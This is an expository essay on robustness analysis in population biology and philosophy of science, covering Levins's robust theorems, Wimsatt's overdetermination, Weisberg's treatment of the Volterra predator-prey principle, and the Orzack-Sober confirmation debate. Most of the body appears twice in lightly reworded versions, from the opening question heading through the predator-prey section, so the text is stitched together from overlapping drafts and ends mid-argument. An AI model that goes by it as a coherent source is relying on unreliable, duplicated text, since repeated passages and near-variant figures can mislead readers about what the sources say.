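# Robustness analysis: Levins's robust theorems and Rosenhead's method of keeping options open

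## What are the two methods called robustness analysis, and how does Levins's work?

Robustness analysis is the name of two unrelated methods. Richard Levins proposed the first in population biology in 1966, for deciding which conclusions to believe when every available model of a system contains false assumptions. He advised trusting the results that several such models share, provided each model is false in a different way. Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues developed the second in operational research, the study of how organizations plan and decide, for choosing the first step in a sequence of decisions. They rate a first step by the share of acceptable later outcomes that it keeps possible. Both methods could be used in planning around AI, since models give different estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability.

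### Why a faithful model fails

A model is a simplified stand-in for a real system, usually a set of equations or a graph, that scientists use to study the system. Nearly every model contains idealizations, which are assumptions the modeller knows to be false but needs in order to build or solve the model. For example, the founders of population genetics (Haldane, Fisher and Wright) assumed an environment that never changes when they investigated whether weak natural selection could account for evolution at all. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, judged this idealization harmless for that purpose, because a selective advantage that varies between 0.001 and 0.01 will have an effect somewhere between that of a constant advantage of 0.001 and that of a constant advantage of 0.01.

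In the 1960s Levins wanted a science of populations that evolve, age and compete while their environment changes, all on similar timescales. The obvious approach was to model this complexity piece by piece, which he guessed would take perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags. He saw three obstacles. First, biologists would have to measure hundreds of parameters, some still only vaguely defined and many requiring a lifetime's work each. Second, nobody at the time could solve the equations, by hand or by computer. Third, any solution would be so complicated that it would mean nothing to a reader. Much better computers now help with the second obstacle but do little about the other two.

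*A strategy to what end?* (Hasnes-Beninson, 2024) describes the dominant programme in Levins's time, ecosystem ecology, whose practitioners began by listing every factor behind a phenomenon and measuring how each affected population density. Levins thought ecological communities were too interconnected for anyone to predict their long-term behaviour that way, so he settled for predicting trends.

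Levins held that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once, so a modeller has to sacrifice one. He chose to sacrifice precision. Hasnes-Beninson reads the trade-off as a limit on what human minds can handle, not a logical contradiction between the three aims.

A model that gives up precision still contains idealizations. Even if it assumes only that some curve rises or bends downward, it has artificial parts, and its user may not know whether a result comes from those parts or from the biology. Readers of a road map don't have this problem, because they know that distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that the paper fibres are irrelevant to the terrain. It is much less obvious which features of a mathematical model are artificial.

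Levins's remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. His slogan for this procedure was "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The core is the set of assumptions that all the models share and that are meant to describe the real system. Auxiliary assumptions vary from model to model and are usually idealizations. If a result keeps appearing while the auxiliary assumptions change, the core probably produces it, and Levins called such a result a robust theorem. More exactly, a robust theorem is the conditional claim that, other things equal, the core produces this result.

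### A result that survives and one that does not

Levins's main example is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches. A niche is, roughly, the range of conditions in which a species does well. A species can broaden its niche by having flexible individuals or by polymorphism, the coexistence of several distinct types in one population. Levins derived the claim in three ways.

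The fitness-set model has two habitats. Each type of organism is fittest under one condition, and its fitness declines as conditions depart from it. Levins assumed that the types' fitness curves differ only in where they peak, which is plainly false. W₁ and W₂ are a type's fitness in the two habitats, and p is the share of habitat 1. If each individual meets both habitats many times during its life, the population grows at the average rate pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂. If the whole population meets one habitat in some generations and the other in the rest, growth multiplies from generation to generation and depends on W₁ᵖ × W₂¹⁻ᵖ.

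Some invented numbers show why this matters. One specialist has fitness 1 in habitat 1 and 0.1 in habitat 2, a second specialist has the reverse, and a generalist has 0.4 in both. Habitat 1 makes up 60% of the environment. When the habitats are mixed in space, the first specialist has an overall fitness of 0.64, a half-and-half mixture of specialists 0.55 and the generalist 0.40, so specialization is favoured. When the habitats alternate in time, the first specialist's fitness drops to about 0.40, because each bad generation reduces the size of all later ones. The mixture stays at 0.55, so polymorphism is favoured. These results hold only if the habitats differ by more than an individual can tolerate. If they are similar enough that the generalist has fitness 0.8 in both, a population of generalists does best in either setting.

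Levins's next model replaces the two habitats with a continuous range of conditions. The fitness curve can take any shape, but the area under it is fixed, so a species that gains fitness in one condition loses it in another. When the conditions are finely mixed in space, the best curve puts all the fitness into the most common condition. When they vary over time, the best curve is W(s) = C × P(s), where P(s) is the frequency of condition s and C is the fixed area. The niche is then exactly as broad as the environment's range of conditions. If that range is wider than any single type can cover, polymorphism is again best.

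Both of these models describe the best population but ignore heredity, and it isn't obvious that evolution would produce that population. The last model therefore includes explicit genetics, with one gene that has two variants and so three genotypes. Mating restricts which mixtures of the three can occur. Levins used Fisher's result that, under fairly general conditions, selection moves gene frequencies toward the values that maximize the average logarithm of fitness. If each individual spends its life in one habitat or the other, and so faces uncertainty, polymorphism is the best strategy when the environment is varied enough. If each individual samples both habitats, polymorphism appears only when the mixed genotype is superior on average, which has nothing to do with hedging against bad times. If one habitat is common enough, there is no polymorphism in either case.

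The three models do agree, but only in outline, and they have more in common than the slogan about independent lies implies. Each limits how well one type can do across different conditions. Each also averages fitness when individuals sample the whole environment and multiplies it when they don't. All three results depend mainly on this contrast between averaging and multiplying, so it belongs to the core, and the theorem is only as good as the contrast. In the genetic model, Fisher's result provides a reason for the multiplication, which the other two models assume.

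For contrast Levins gave a result that he considered fragile: that a high intrinsic growth rate leads to a smaller average population. He stated that it follows from the logistic equation, the standard model of growth toward a limit,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. Another biologist, Egbert Leigh, had found the same result in a system of many predators and prey with no K in it at all. Two quite different models therefore agreed, and Levins still did not trust the result. He traced both derivations to one feature. In these equations a high r speeds up a population's recovery when it is small, and it also speeds up the crash when the population is too large. Nobody had intended that second effect, and whether a real species shows it depends on how the species uses its resources.

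A small change to the logistic equation reverses the result. If we add a term −px for losses to an outside predator, the population settles where growth balances those losses, at x = K(1 − p/r). With K = 1000 and p = 0.2, that is 600 when r = 0.5 and 800 when r = 1. The faster-growing population is now larger because it replaces its losses more easily.

The result may be weaker still. Levins did not print his derivation from the plain logistic. In that equation, a constant K leads to a population of K whatever the value of r, so r can matter only if something fluctuates. Boyce and Daley (1980), in *Population Tracking of Fluctuating Environments and Natural Selection for Tracking Ability*, let K fluctuate and found that the average population rises with r. If K spends half its time at 500 and half at 1500, their formulas put the average near 750 for a very slow-growing population and near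 1000 for a very fast-growing one. At least for this kind of fluctuation, the plain equation gives the opposite of what Levins concluded from it, even without an outside predator.

### Agreement among methods that only seem independent

The philosopher William Wimsatt thought Levins had described one case of something much more general. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) applied the word "robust" to anything that stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. We take a table to be real partly because we see and feel its edges in the same place, and physicists trust a quantity more when unrelated instruments give the same value. Wimsatt's procedure is to collect independent methods, identify the results they share, find out how far the agreement extends, and explain why it fails where it does.

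He supported this with simple probability. Suppose each step in an argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An argument that needs ten such steps is sound only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). But if three independent arguments support the same conclusion, and each has a 10% chance of failing, all three fail only once in a thousand times. Wimsatt therefore advised fallible thinkers to avoid long chains of reasoning and look for several short arguments for the same conclusion.

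Thompson (2026), in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*, traces much of the idea to a second source besides Levins, the social scientist Donald Campbell. Campbell worried about how psychologists could know that a test measures what they think it measures. Suppose people fill in questionnaires about their own courage and friendliness, and the scores correlate. The scores may correlate only because the same people like to look good on questionnaires. It is more telling if people's reports of their own courage match their friends' reports. Campbell and his co-author Donald Fiske therefore wanted measurements of one trait by two different methods to correlate more strongly than measurements of two traits by one method.

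Wimsatt's arithmetic depends on the methods being independent, as he knew. Methods can share a fault that nobody has noticed, and then agree because of it. He mentioned IQ scales, whose critics had made this complaint, but his fullest example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. By the late 1970s biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them implied that it would rarely matter in nature. Then Michael Wade ran experiments with flour beetles in which group selection was strong enough to overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

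Wade re-examined the twelve models and found five recurring assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption was biologically wrong, and each one weakened group selection. One in effect let groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction drive selection far more strongly. Wimsatt attributed the pattern to a shared habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals, which made the same simplifications look natural to all the modellers. He did not attribute it to prejudice, because some of them were sympathetic to group selection. In the terms used above, the core contained false assumptions, which varying the auxiliary assumptions could not have exposed.

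### Four steps, with predators and prey

Levins gave no general procedure for robustness analysis, but Weisberg (2005) set out one with four steps in *Robustness Analysis*. The analyst first examines a varied group of models for a shared result, and then finds the core structure that produces it in each model. The third step is to interpret the mathematics as a claim about real things. The fourth is to test how much the situation can change before the core structure no longer produces the result.

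Weisberg's example comes from the Adriatic, where fishing declined during the First World War. Fishery statistics showed predatory fish becoming more common relative to their prey, then the proportions shifting back when the fleets returned after the war. The mathematician Vito Volterra set out to explain why. According to *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017), critics have disputed the statistics, but the principle Volterra found doesn't depend on them. Under this principle, anything that harms both predators and prey, such as fishing or a general pesticide, raises the number of prey relative to predators.

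The simplest model that yields it has two equations, with V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Prey multiply at rate r, and predators catch them at a rate set by a. Predators turn the catch into offspring at rate b and die at rate m. The two populations cycle forever, but their averages over time equal the values at which both would stay constant. The predator population is constant when the number of prey, V, is m/(ab), and the prey population is constant when the number of predators, P, is r/a. The ratio of average predators to average prey is therefore rb/m.

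The average number of prey is the number that feeds predators just well enough for their births to match their deaths, so it does not depend on how fast prey breed. If predators die faster, they need more food to keep their numbers steady, and the average number of prey rises, even when whatever is killing the predators also kills prey.

In this example, r = 1, a = 0.01, b = 0.1 and m = 0.5. A pesticide then lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The table shows the results for this model and for one in which the environment can support at most K = 2000 prey, so that the growth term becomes r(1 − V/K)V.

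| Model | Pesticide | Prey | Predators | Predators per prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on prey | no | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| No limit on prey | yes | 700 | 80 | 0.114 |
| Limit K = 2000 | no | 500 | 75 | 0.15 |
| Limit K = 2000 | yes | 700 | 52 | 0.074 |

With the limit on prey, the endless cycles disappear and the populations settle down, so the cycling was an artefact of leaving the limit out. The effect of the pesticide remains. Weisberg also found the pesticide effect in a model that limits how much predators can eat. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) moved further from the original equations and found it in simulations that track individual animals. They distinguish robustness to changes in parameters, causal structure and mathematical framework, and the principle is robust to all three.

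For the second step, Weisberg borrowed the ecologist Joan Roughgarden's description of the core, in which the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. The formulas r/a and m/(ab) are the purest case, since each contains only one of these two rates. The third step interprets r as the breeding of actual sardines, and a pesticide as a drop in r together with a rise in m.

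The fourth step needed more work than Weisberg gave it. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* replaces the separate equation models with one broad class that contains them, and proves that a pesticide must lower the ratio of predators to prey at equilibrium if two conditions hold. As prey become more numerous, their growth per head must never rise, and each predator's catch must always rise. The principle can fail if scarce prey breed better as their numbers recover, or if prey that are toxic or get in the way are harder to eat in large numbers. Weisberg and Reisman's wording is therefore too weak, because it required only that more prey mean more predators and more predators mean fewer prey. When predators have limited appetites, the model can also cycle indefinitely, and nobody had shown that its equilibrium equals its average, as it does in Volterra's model. A result about the equilibrium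 may therefore not describe what a fisherman would count.

The proof also shows that Weisberg's equation models had given the same answer because they were special cases of one model, so their agreement was not independent evidence. I would not call that a failure of the method, since comparing the special cases suggested looking for the general one.

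## What are the two methods called robustness analysis, and how does Levins's work?

Robustness analysis is the name of two unrelated methods. Richard Levins proposed one in population biology in 1966, for deciding which conclusions to believe when every available model of a system contains false assumptions. He advised trusting the results that several such models, each false in a different way, have in common. Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues developed the other in operational research, the study of how organizations plan and decide. They use it to choose the first step in a sequence of decisions, rating each option by the share of acceptable later outcomes that it leaves within reach. Both methods could be used in planning around AI, since different models give different estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability.

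### Why a faithful model fails

In Levins's field, a model is a simplified version of a real system, usually a set of equations or a graph, that scientists study to learn about the system. Nearly every model contains idealizations, which are assumptions that the modeller knows are false but needs in order to build or solve the model. The founders of population genetics (Haldane, Fisher and Wright) assumed an environment that never changes. They knew this was false, but they wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could account for evolution at all. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) judged the idealization harmless for that purpose, because a selective advantage that varies between 0.001 and 0.01 will have an effect somewhere between the effects of constant advantages of 0.001 and 0.01.

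By the 1960s biologists were asking harder questions. Levins wanted a science of populations that evolve, age and compete while their environment changes, all on similar timescales. The obvious approach was to model every part of this, which he guessed would take perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags. He saw three obstacles. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of parameters, some still only vaguely defined and many a lifetime's work each. Nobody could solve the equations, on paper or on the computers of the day. And any solution would be too complicated to mean anything to its reader. Better computers have since helped with the second obstacle but done little for the other two.

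Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, describes ecosystem ecology as the dominant programme of the time. Its practitioners began by listing every factor behind a phenomenon and measuring the effect of each on population density. Levins thought ecological communities were too interconnected for this method to predict their long-term behaviour, so he settled for predicting trends.

Levins held that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once, so a modeller has to sacrifice one. He chose to sacrifice precision. Hasnes-Beninson reads this trade-off as a limit on what human minds can handle rather than a logical contradiction among the three aims.

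A model that gives up precision still contains idealizations. Even if it assumes only that some curve rises or bends downward, its user may not know whether a result comes from the model's artificial parts or from the biology. Readers of a road map know that distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that the paper fibres carry no information about the terrain. It is much harder to tell which features of a mathematical model represent the biology.

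Levins's remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. His slogan for this procedure was "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The assumptions that all the models share, and that modellers intend as a description of the real system, are the core. Auxiliary assumptions vary from model to model and are usually idealizations. If a result keeps appearing while the auxiliary assumptions change, the core probably produces it, and Levins called such a result a robust theorem. More exactly, a robust theorem is the conditional claim that, other things equal, the core produces the result.

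### A result that survives and one that does not

Levins's main example is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches. A niche is, roughly, the range of conditions in which a species does well. A species can broaden its niche by having flexible individuals or by polymorphism, the coexistence of several distinct types in one population. Levins derived the claim in three ways.

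The fitness-set model has two habitats. Each type of organism has an optimal condition, and its fitness declines as conditions move away from it. Levins assumed that the curve of decline has the same shape for every type and differs only in where it peaks, which is plainly false. W₁ and W₂ are a type's fitness in the two habitats, and p is the share of habitat 1. If each individual meets both habitats many times during its life, the population grows at the average rate pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂. If the whole population meets one habitat in some generations and the other in the rest, growth multiplies across generations, and the long-run growth rate per generation is W₁ᵖ × W₂¹⁻ᵖ.

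Some invented numbers show why this matters. One specialist has fitness 1 in habitat 1 and 0.1 in habitat 2, a second specialist has the reverse, and a generalist has 0.4 in both. Habitat 1 makes up 60% of the environment. When the habitats form a fine patchwork in space, the first specialist does best, scoring 0.64 against 0.55 for a half-and-half mixture of specialists and 0.40 for the generalist. When the habitats alternate in time, the first specialist drops to about 0.40, because fitness multiplies across generations and each bad generation reduces all later ones. The mixture still scores 0.55 and now does best. So variation in time favours polymorphism, whereas variation in space favours specialization. This holds only if the habitats differ by more than an individual can tolerate. If they are similar enough that the generalist scores 0.8 in both, a population of generalists does best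 in either setting.

Levins's next model replaces the two habitats with a continuous range of conditions. The fitness curve can take any shape, but the area under it is fixed, so whatever fitness a species gains in one condition it loses in another. In a fine spatial patchwork, the best curve puts all the fitness into the most common condition. When conditions vary over time, the best curve is W(s) = C × P(s), where P(s) is the frequency of condition s and C is the fixed area. The niche is then exactly as broad as the range of conditions. If no single type can cover that range, polymorphism is again best.

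Both of these models describe the best population but ignore heredity, and it isn't obvious that evolution would produce that population. The last model therefore includes an explicit genetic system, in which one gene has two variants, giving three genotypes. Mating restricts which mixtures of the three can occur. Levins used Fisher's result that selection, under fairly general conditions, moves gene frequencies toward the highest average of the logarithm of fitness. If each individual spends its life in one habitat or the other, and so faces uncertainty, polymorphism is the best strategy when the environment is sufficiently varied. If each individual samples both habitats, polymorphism appears only when the mixed genotype is superior on average, which is unrelated to hedging against bad times. In either case, there is no polymorphism if one habitat is common enough.

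The three models agree in outline, but they have more in common than the slogan about independent lies implies. In each, a type that suits one condition may do badly in another. Each also averages fitness when individuals sample the whole environment and multiplies it when they don't. The result in all three depends mostly on this contrast between averaging and multiplying, so the contrast belongs to the core, and the theorem is only as sound as the contrast. The genetic model adds a reason for the multiplication, which comes from Fisher's result.

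For contrast Levins gave a result that he considered fragile: that a high intrinsic growth rate leads to a smaller average population. He stated that it follows from the logistic equation, the standard model of growth toward a limit,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. Another biologist, Egbert Leigh, had found the same result in a system of many predators and prey with no K in it at all. Two quite different models therefore agreed, and Levins still did not trust the result. He traced both derivations to one feature. In these equations a high r speeds up a population's recovery when it is small, and it also speeds up the crash when the population is too large. Nobody had intended that second effect, and whether a real species shows it depends on how the species uses its resources.

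A small change to the logistic equation reverses the result. If we add a term −px, where p is now the rate of loss to an outside predator, the population settles where growth balances those losses, at x = K(1 − p/r). With K = 1000 and p = 0.2, that is 600 when r = 0.5 and 800 when r = 1. The faster-growing population is now larger because it replaces its losses more easily.

The result may be weaker still. Levins did not print his derivation from the plain logistic equation. In that equation, a constant K leads to a population of K whatever the value of r, so r can matter only if something fluctuates. Boyce and Daley (1980), in *Population Tracking of Fluctuating Environments and Natural Selection for Tracking Ability*, let K fluctuate and found that the average population rises with r. If K spends half its time at 500 and half at 1500, their formulas give an average near 750 for a very slow-growing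 population and near 1000 for a very fast-growing one. At least for this kind of fluctuation, the plain equation gives the opposite of what Levins concluded from it, without any outside predator.

### Agreement among methods that only seem independent

The philosopher William Wimsatt thought Levins had described one case of something much more general. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) called something "robust" if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. People take a table to be real partly because they see and feel its edges in the same place, and an experimenter trusts a quantity more when unrelated instruments give the same value. Wimsatt's procedure is to collect independent methods, look for results they share, find out how far the agreement extends, and explain where it fails.

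Wimsatt supported this with simple probability. If each step in an argument has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, an argument that needs ten steps in a row is sound only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If three independent arguments support the same conclusion and each has a 10% chance of failing, all three fail only once in a thousand times. Wimsatt advised fallible thinkers to avoid long chains of reasoning, and he preferred theories that offer several short routes to the same conclusion.

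Wimsatt also drew on the social scientist Donald Campbell, to whom Thompson (2026), in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*, traces much of the idea. Campbell worried about how psychologists could know that a test measures what they think it measures. Suppose that people fill in questionnaires about their own courage and friendliness, and that the scores correlate. The scores may correlate only because the same people like to look good on questionnaires. It is more telling if people's own reports of their courage match their friends' reports. Campbell and his co-author Donald Fiske therefore wanted measurements of one trait by two different methods to agree more closely than measurements of two traits by one method.

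Wimsatt's arithmetic depends on the methods being independent, as he recognized. If methods share an unnoticed fault, their agreement may reflect only that fault. He mentioned IQ scales, whose critics had made this complaint, but his fullest example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. By the late 1970s biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them implied that it would rarely matter in nature. Then Michael Wade ran experiments with flour beetles in which group selection was strong and could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

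When Wade reexamined the twelve models, he found five recurring assumptions. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. All five assumptions were biologically wrong, and each weakened group selection. One in effect let groups differ in lifespan but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction drive selection far more strongly. Wimsatt blamed a shared habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals, which made the same simplifications look natural to all the modellers. He did not attribute the pattern to hostility, since some of them were sympathetic to group selection. False assumptions had slipped into the core, and varying the auxiliary assumptions could never have exposed them.

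### Four steps, with predators and prey

Levins gave no general procedure for robustness analysis, but Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, set one out in four steps. The modeler first examines a varied group of models for a shared result, and then finds the core that produces that result in each model. The third step is to interpret the mathematics as a claim about real things, and the fourth is to test how much the situation can change before the core stops producing the result.

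Weisberg's example goes back to the First World War, when fishing in the Adriatic declined and fishery statistics showed predatory fish becoming more common relative to their prey. After the war the fleets returned and the proportions shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra set out to explain why. According to *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017), critics have disputed the statistics, but the principle Volterra derived doesn't depend on them, since it is a claim about models: anything that harms both predators and prey, such as fishing or a general pesticide, raises the number of prey relative to predators.

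The simplest model that yields it has two equations, with V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Prey (V) multiply at rate r, and predators (P) catch them at a rate that depends on a. Predators turn the catch into offspring at rate b and die at rate m. The two populations cycle forever, but their averages over time equal the values at which both equations are zero. The predator equation is zero when V = m/(ab), and the prey equation is zero when P = r/a, so the ratio of average predators to average prey is rb/m.

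The average number of prey is the number that feeds the predators just well enough for their births to match their deaths, so it does not depend on how fast prey breed. If predators die faster, they need more food to keep their numbers steady, and the average number of prey rises, even when whatever kills the predators also kills prey.

In this example, r = 1, a = 0.01, b = 0.1 and m = 0.5. A pesticide then lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The table shows the results for this model and for one in which the environment can support at most K = 2000 prey, so the growth term becomes r(1 − V/K)V.

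| Model | Pesticide | Prey | Predators | Predators per prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on prey | no | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| No limit on prey | yes | 700 | 80 | 0.114 |
| Limit K = 2000 | no | 500 | 75 | 0.15 |
| Limit K = 2000 | yes | 700 | 52 | 0.074 |

With the limit on prey, the populations settle down instead of cycling endlessly, so the cycling was an artefact of leaving the limit out. The effect of the pesticide remains. Weisberg found the same effect in a model that limits how much predators can eat. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) moved further from the original equations and found it in simulations that track individual animals. They distinguish robustness to changes in parameters, causal structure and mathematical framework, and conclude that the Volterra principle has all three.

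For the second step, Weisberg borrowed the ecologist Joan Roughgarden's description of the core, in which the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The formulas r/a for predators and m/(ab) for prey show this in its purest form. In the third step, r stands for the breeding of actual fish, and a pesticide is represented by a drop in r together with a rise in m.

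The fourth step needed more work than Weisberg gave it. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* replaces his separate equation models with one broad class that contains them, and proves that a pesticide must lower the equilibrium ratio of predators to prey if two conditions hold. As prey become more numerous, their growth per head must never rise, and each predator's catch must always rise. The principle can fail where growth per head rises faster than the catch, as may happen when prey are scarce and breed better as their numbers recover. Where prey are toxic or get in the way, the catch may shrink as they multiply, and the proof no longer applies. The first kind of failure is a counterexample to Weisberg and Reisman's wording of the principle, which required only that more prey mean more predators and more predators mean fewer prey. Weisberg also left a gap in the case of predators with limited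 appetites. That model can cycle indefinitely, and he did not show that its equilibrium equals its average, as it does in Volterra's model, so a result about the equilibrium may not describe what a fisherman would count.

The proof also shows that Weisberg's equation models gave the same answer because they were special cases of one model, so they were not really independent. The method is still useful, since comparing special cases is a good way to discover that there is a general result to look for.

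Weisberg's robust theorem for predators and prey is that, other things equal, if the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the abundance of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the abundance of prey, then a general pesticide will increase the abundance of prey and decrease that of predators. Anyone applying a robust theorem still has to find out whether the core is present in a particular lake or fishery, and whether something else there interferes. Philosophers also dispute whether agreement among the models is itself evidence for the theorem.

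## Is agreement among idealized models evidence about the world?

The best-known objection to Levins's method is that nobody can learn about nature just by comparing models. Orzack and Sober took Levins to mean that a result's robustness can be evidence for its truth, independently of any observation (*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, 1993). They had some grounds for this reading, since Levins had written that a certain non-robust theorem "cannot be asserted as a biological fact". The dispute is about confirmation, which here means an increase in the probability that a claim is true, even if the claim remains improbable.

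Suppose that several models all imply a result R. If a modeller knows that at least one of them is true, R must be true, because a true model has only true consequences. If the modeller knows that all of them are false, their agreement doesn't prove R, because false assumptions can imply false conclusions. Agreement also doesn't prove R if the modeller doesn't know whether any of the models is true. Weisberg, who restated this argument in order to answer it, noted that it is most serious when all the models are false, since that is when people turn to robustness analysis.

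Models that agree on a result can make it probable even when nobody knows whether any of them is true. Suppose that three models contradict one another, that each has a 20% chance of being true, and that all three imply R. Then R has at least a 60% chance of being true, and a fourth such model would raise that minimum to 80%. This doesn't help Levins, because his models contain assumptions that everyone knows to be false. Each has no chance of being true as a whole, so the minimum stays at zero however many he adds.

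### Levins's reply

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered in the same issue of the journal. He objected that the argument treats each model as a single claim, true or false, when a useful model is partly true and partly false. The problem he had posed was how to find out what follows from the true part. Call the core C and the sets of auxiliary assumptions V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. Each model combines C with one of the V's, and each implies R. It follows that

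C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) ⇒ R

If the V's cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so C alone implies R. If they don't, a wider range of V's still justifies more confidence that C implies R. Levins thought that, given a wide enough range, a modeller may claim that C usually implies R, which is "not very exciting as a mathematical theorem but may be good biology". He held that biologists still need observation to choose the core and plausible V's, and later to test the predictions.

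The reasoning is valid when the V's cover every possibility, because if C is true and one of the V's must hold, then one of the models is true and R follows. Orzack and Sober had already accepted this, and such complete coverage is rare. Weisberg's first two predator-prey models, one without a limit on prey and one with, don't provide it, because the second uses one particular formula for the limit and real limits can take many other forms. The later general proof of the Volterra principle does cover a whole class of forms, but anyone who has the proof no longer needs the separate models as evidence.

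Usually every V is an idealization. The statement "V₁ or V₂ or V₃" is then false, and the formula doesn't apply to the real system, whose V nobody has tried. A modeller who still expects C to produce R there is generalizing from a sample, reasoning that R has followed under every V so far and so probably follows under the true one. That can be good reasoning, but it depends on how modellers chose the sample, and they often choose V's that make the equations solvable.

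So Levins did answer the charge of ignoring observation, but partly by changing the claim at issue from R to "if C, then R".

### Weisberg's division of labour

Weisberg accepted Orzack and Sober's argument for arbitrary sets of models and agreed that robustness analysis doesn't confirm anything. On his account, it finds robust theorems, which are supported by what he called low-level confirmation, meaning evidence that a type of mathematics can adequately represent a type of system. Suppose a biologist finds that a population has followed the logistic equation for 20 generations. Predicting that it will continue to do so is risky. It is much safer to say that the equation will keep predicting the population's size as long as growth remains logistic, because biologists have long used such mathematics successfully. Ecologists similarly trust pairs of differential equations to represent predators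 and prey, which allows them to read "R follows from C" in the mathematics as "C causes R" in a lake.

Low-level confirmation can't be the only support for a robust theorem. The same well-tried mathematics yields both the Volterra principle and the endless cycles, but ecologists have reason to take the principle more seriously, because only the principle still holds when a limit on prey is added to the model. Robustness therefore makes some difference to what they should believe, whatever we call it. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, called robustness analysis a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

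Weisberg also proposed a way to judge whether the core is present in nature when data are hard to get. He argued that if a sufficiently varied set of models all contain the core, the real phenomenon very likely has a corresponding causal structure. This argument is much weaker, because the core is in every model only because modellers put it there. The group-selection models shared false assumptions for the same reason.

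Biologists may need such substitutes for data less than they once did. In *Modeling in Biology*, Orzack and McLoone (2019) write that biology now has plenty of data and that biologists increasingly look for models whose predictions are not robust, because each model closely fits one system. One of their examples is a model of immune-cell signalling with hundreds of reaction steps, based on experiments on that pathway. Robustness analysis matters more in subjects such as economics and much of ecology, where researchers often can't run the experiment that would settle the question.

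### Idealizations that nobody has replaced

The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh had earlier defended Levins's claim that modellers must trade generality, realism and precision against one another, but he was much more critical of robustness analysis. In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) called it a method of discovery rather than confirmation, and objected that modellers replace some idealizations and leave the rest. For example, Henry Horn checked that the result of his forest succession model did not depend on the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one. He did not do the same for the model's other false assumptions, any of which could still be producing the result. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis provides confirmation only when modellers have dealt with every false assumption.

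Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, turned this into a dilemma. When a modeller replaces a worrying idealization, the new assumption is either true or another idealization. If it is true, the modeller didn't need robustness analysis, and if it is another idealization, the worry remains.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, replied that no model could meet this standard, since only reality is free of false assumptions. They argued that, by the same logic, a model whose gravitational constant is about 0.3% too small would not represent gravity at all. Their own claim was weaker than their critics had supposed. They held that each replacement makes it somewhat more reasonable to believe that the core produces the result, provided the core is already fairly realistic. They agreed that Horn's single replacement was not enough.

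The comparison with gravity is too generous to ecology and economics. A physicist can calculate what a 0.3% error does to an orbit, but ecologists and economists usually have no background theory for working out how much an idealization distorts a result. Weisberg pointed out that this is why they need robustness analysis. Still, Kuorikoski and colleagues are right that demanding perfection would rule out every model, and the dilemma also leaves out the possibility that a result doesn't depend on the idealized assumption. If a pesticide favours prey both in a model where prey can hide and in one where they can't, the effect doesn't depend on whether they can hide, even if the modeller describes hiding unrealistically. This reduces the worry about that assumption, but not about the others.

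Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's other example was the revenue equivalence theorem, which states roughly that, under certain conditions, different types of auction bring in the same revenue on average. The theorem fails if bidders' valuations depend on one another. Kuorikoski and colleagues did not accept this as a counterexample, because economists had learned by varying the assumptions that the theorem depends on a false assumption. Its robustness in other respects is therefore no reason to expect equal revenues in real auctions.

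### How independent are the lies?

Replacing one idealization with another helps only if the new one doesn't introduce the same error. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argued that models are rarely independent in this way, because modellers choose assumptions that yield the theorem they want and share a modelling framework with their colleagues.

Suppose, for example, that a modeller thinks a model's result is equally likely to come from its core or from an auxiliary assumption. Three new models with the same core but different auxiliary assumptions then give the same result, as they were bound to do if the core is responsible. If each had only a 50% chance of giving that result when an auxiliary assumption was responsible, the probability that the core is responsible rises from 50% to 89%. If the new assumptions are so similar to the old ones that this chance was 90% for each model, the probability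 rises only to 58%.

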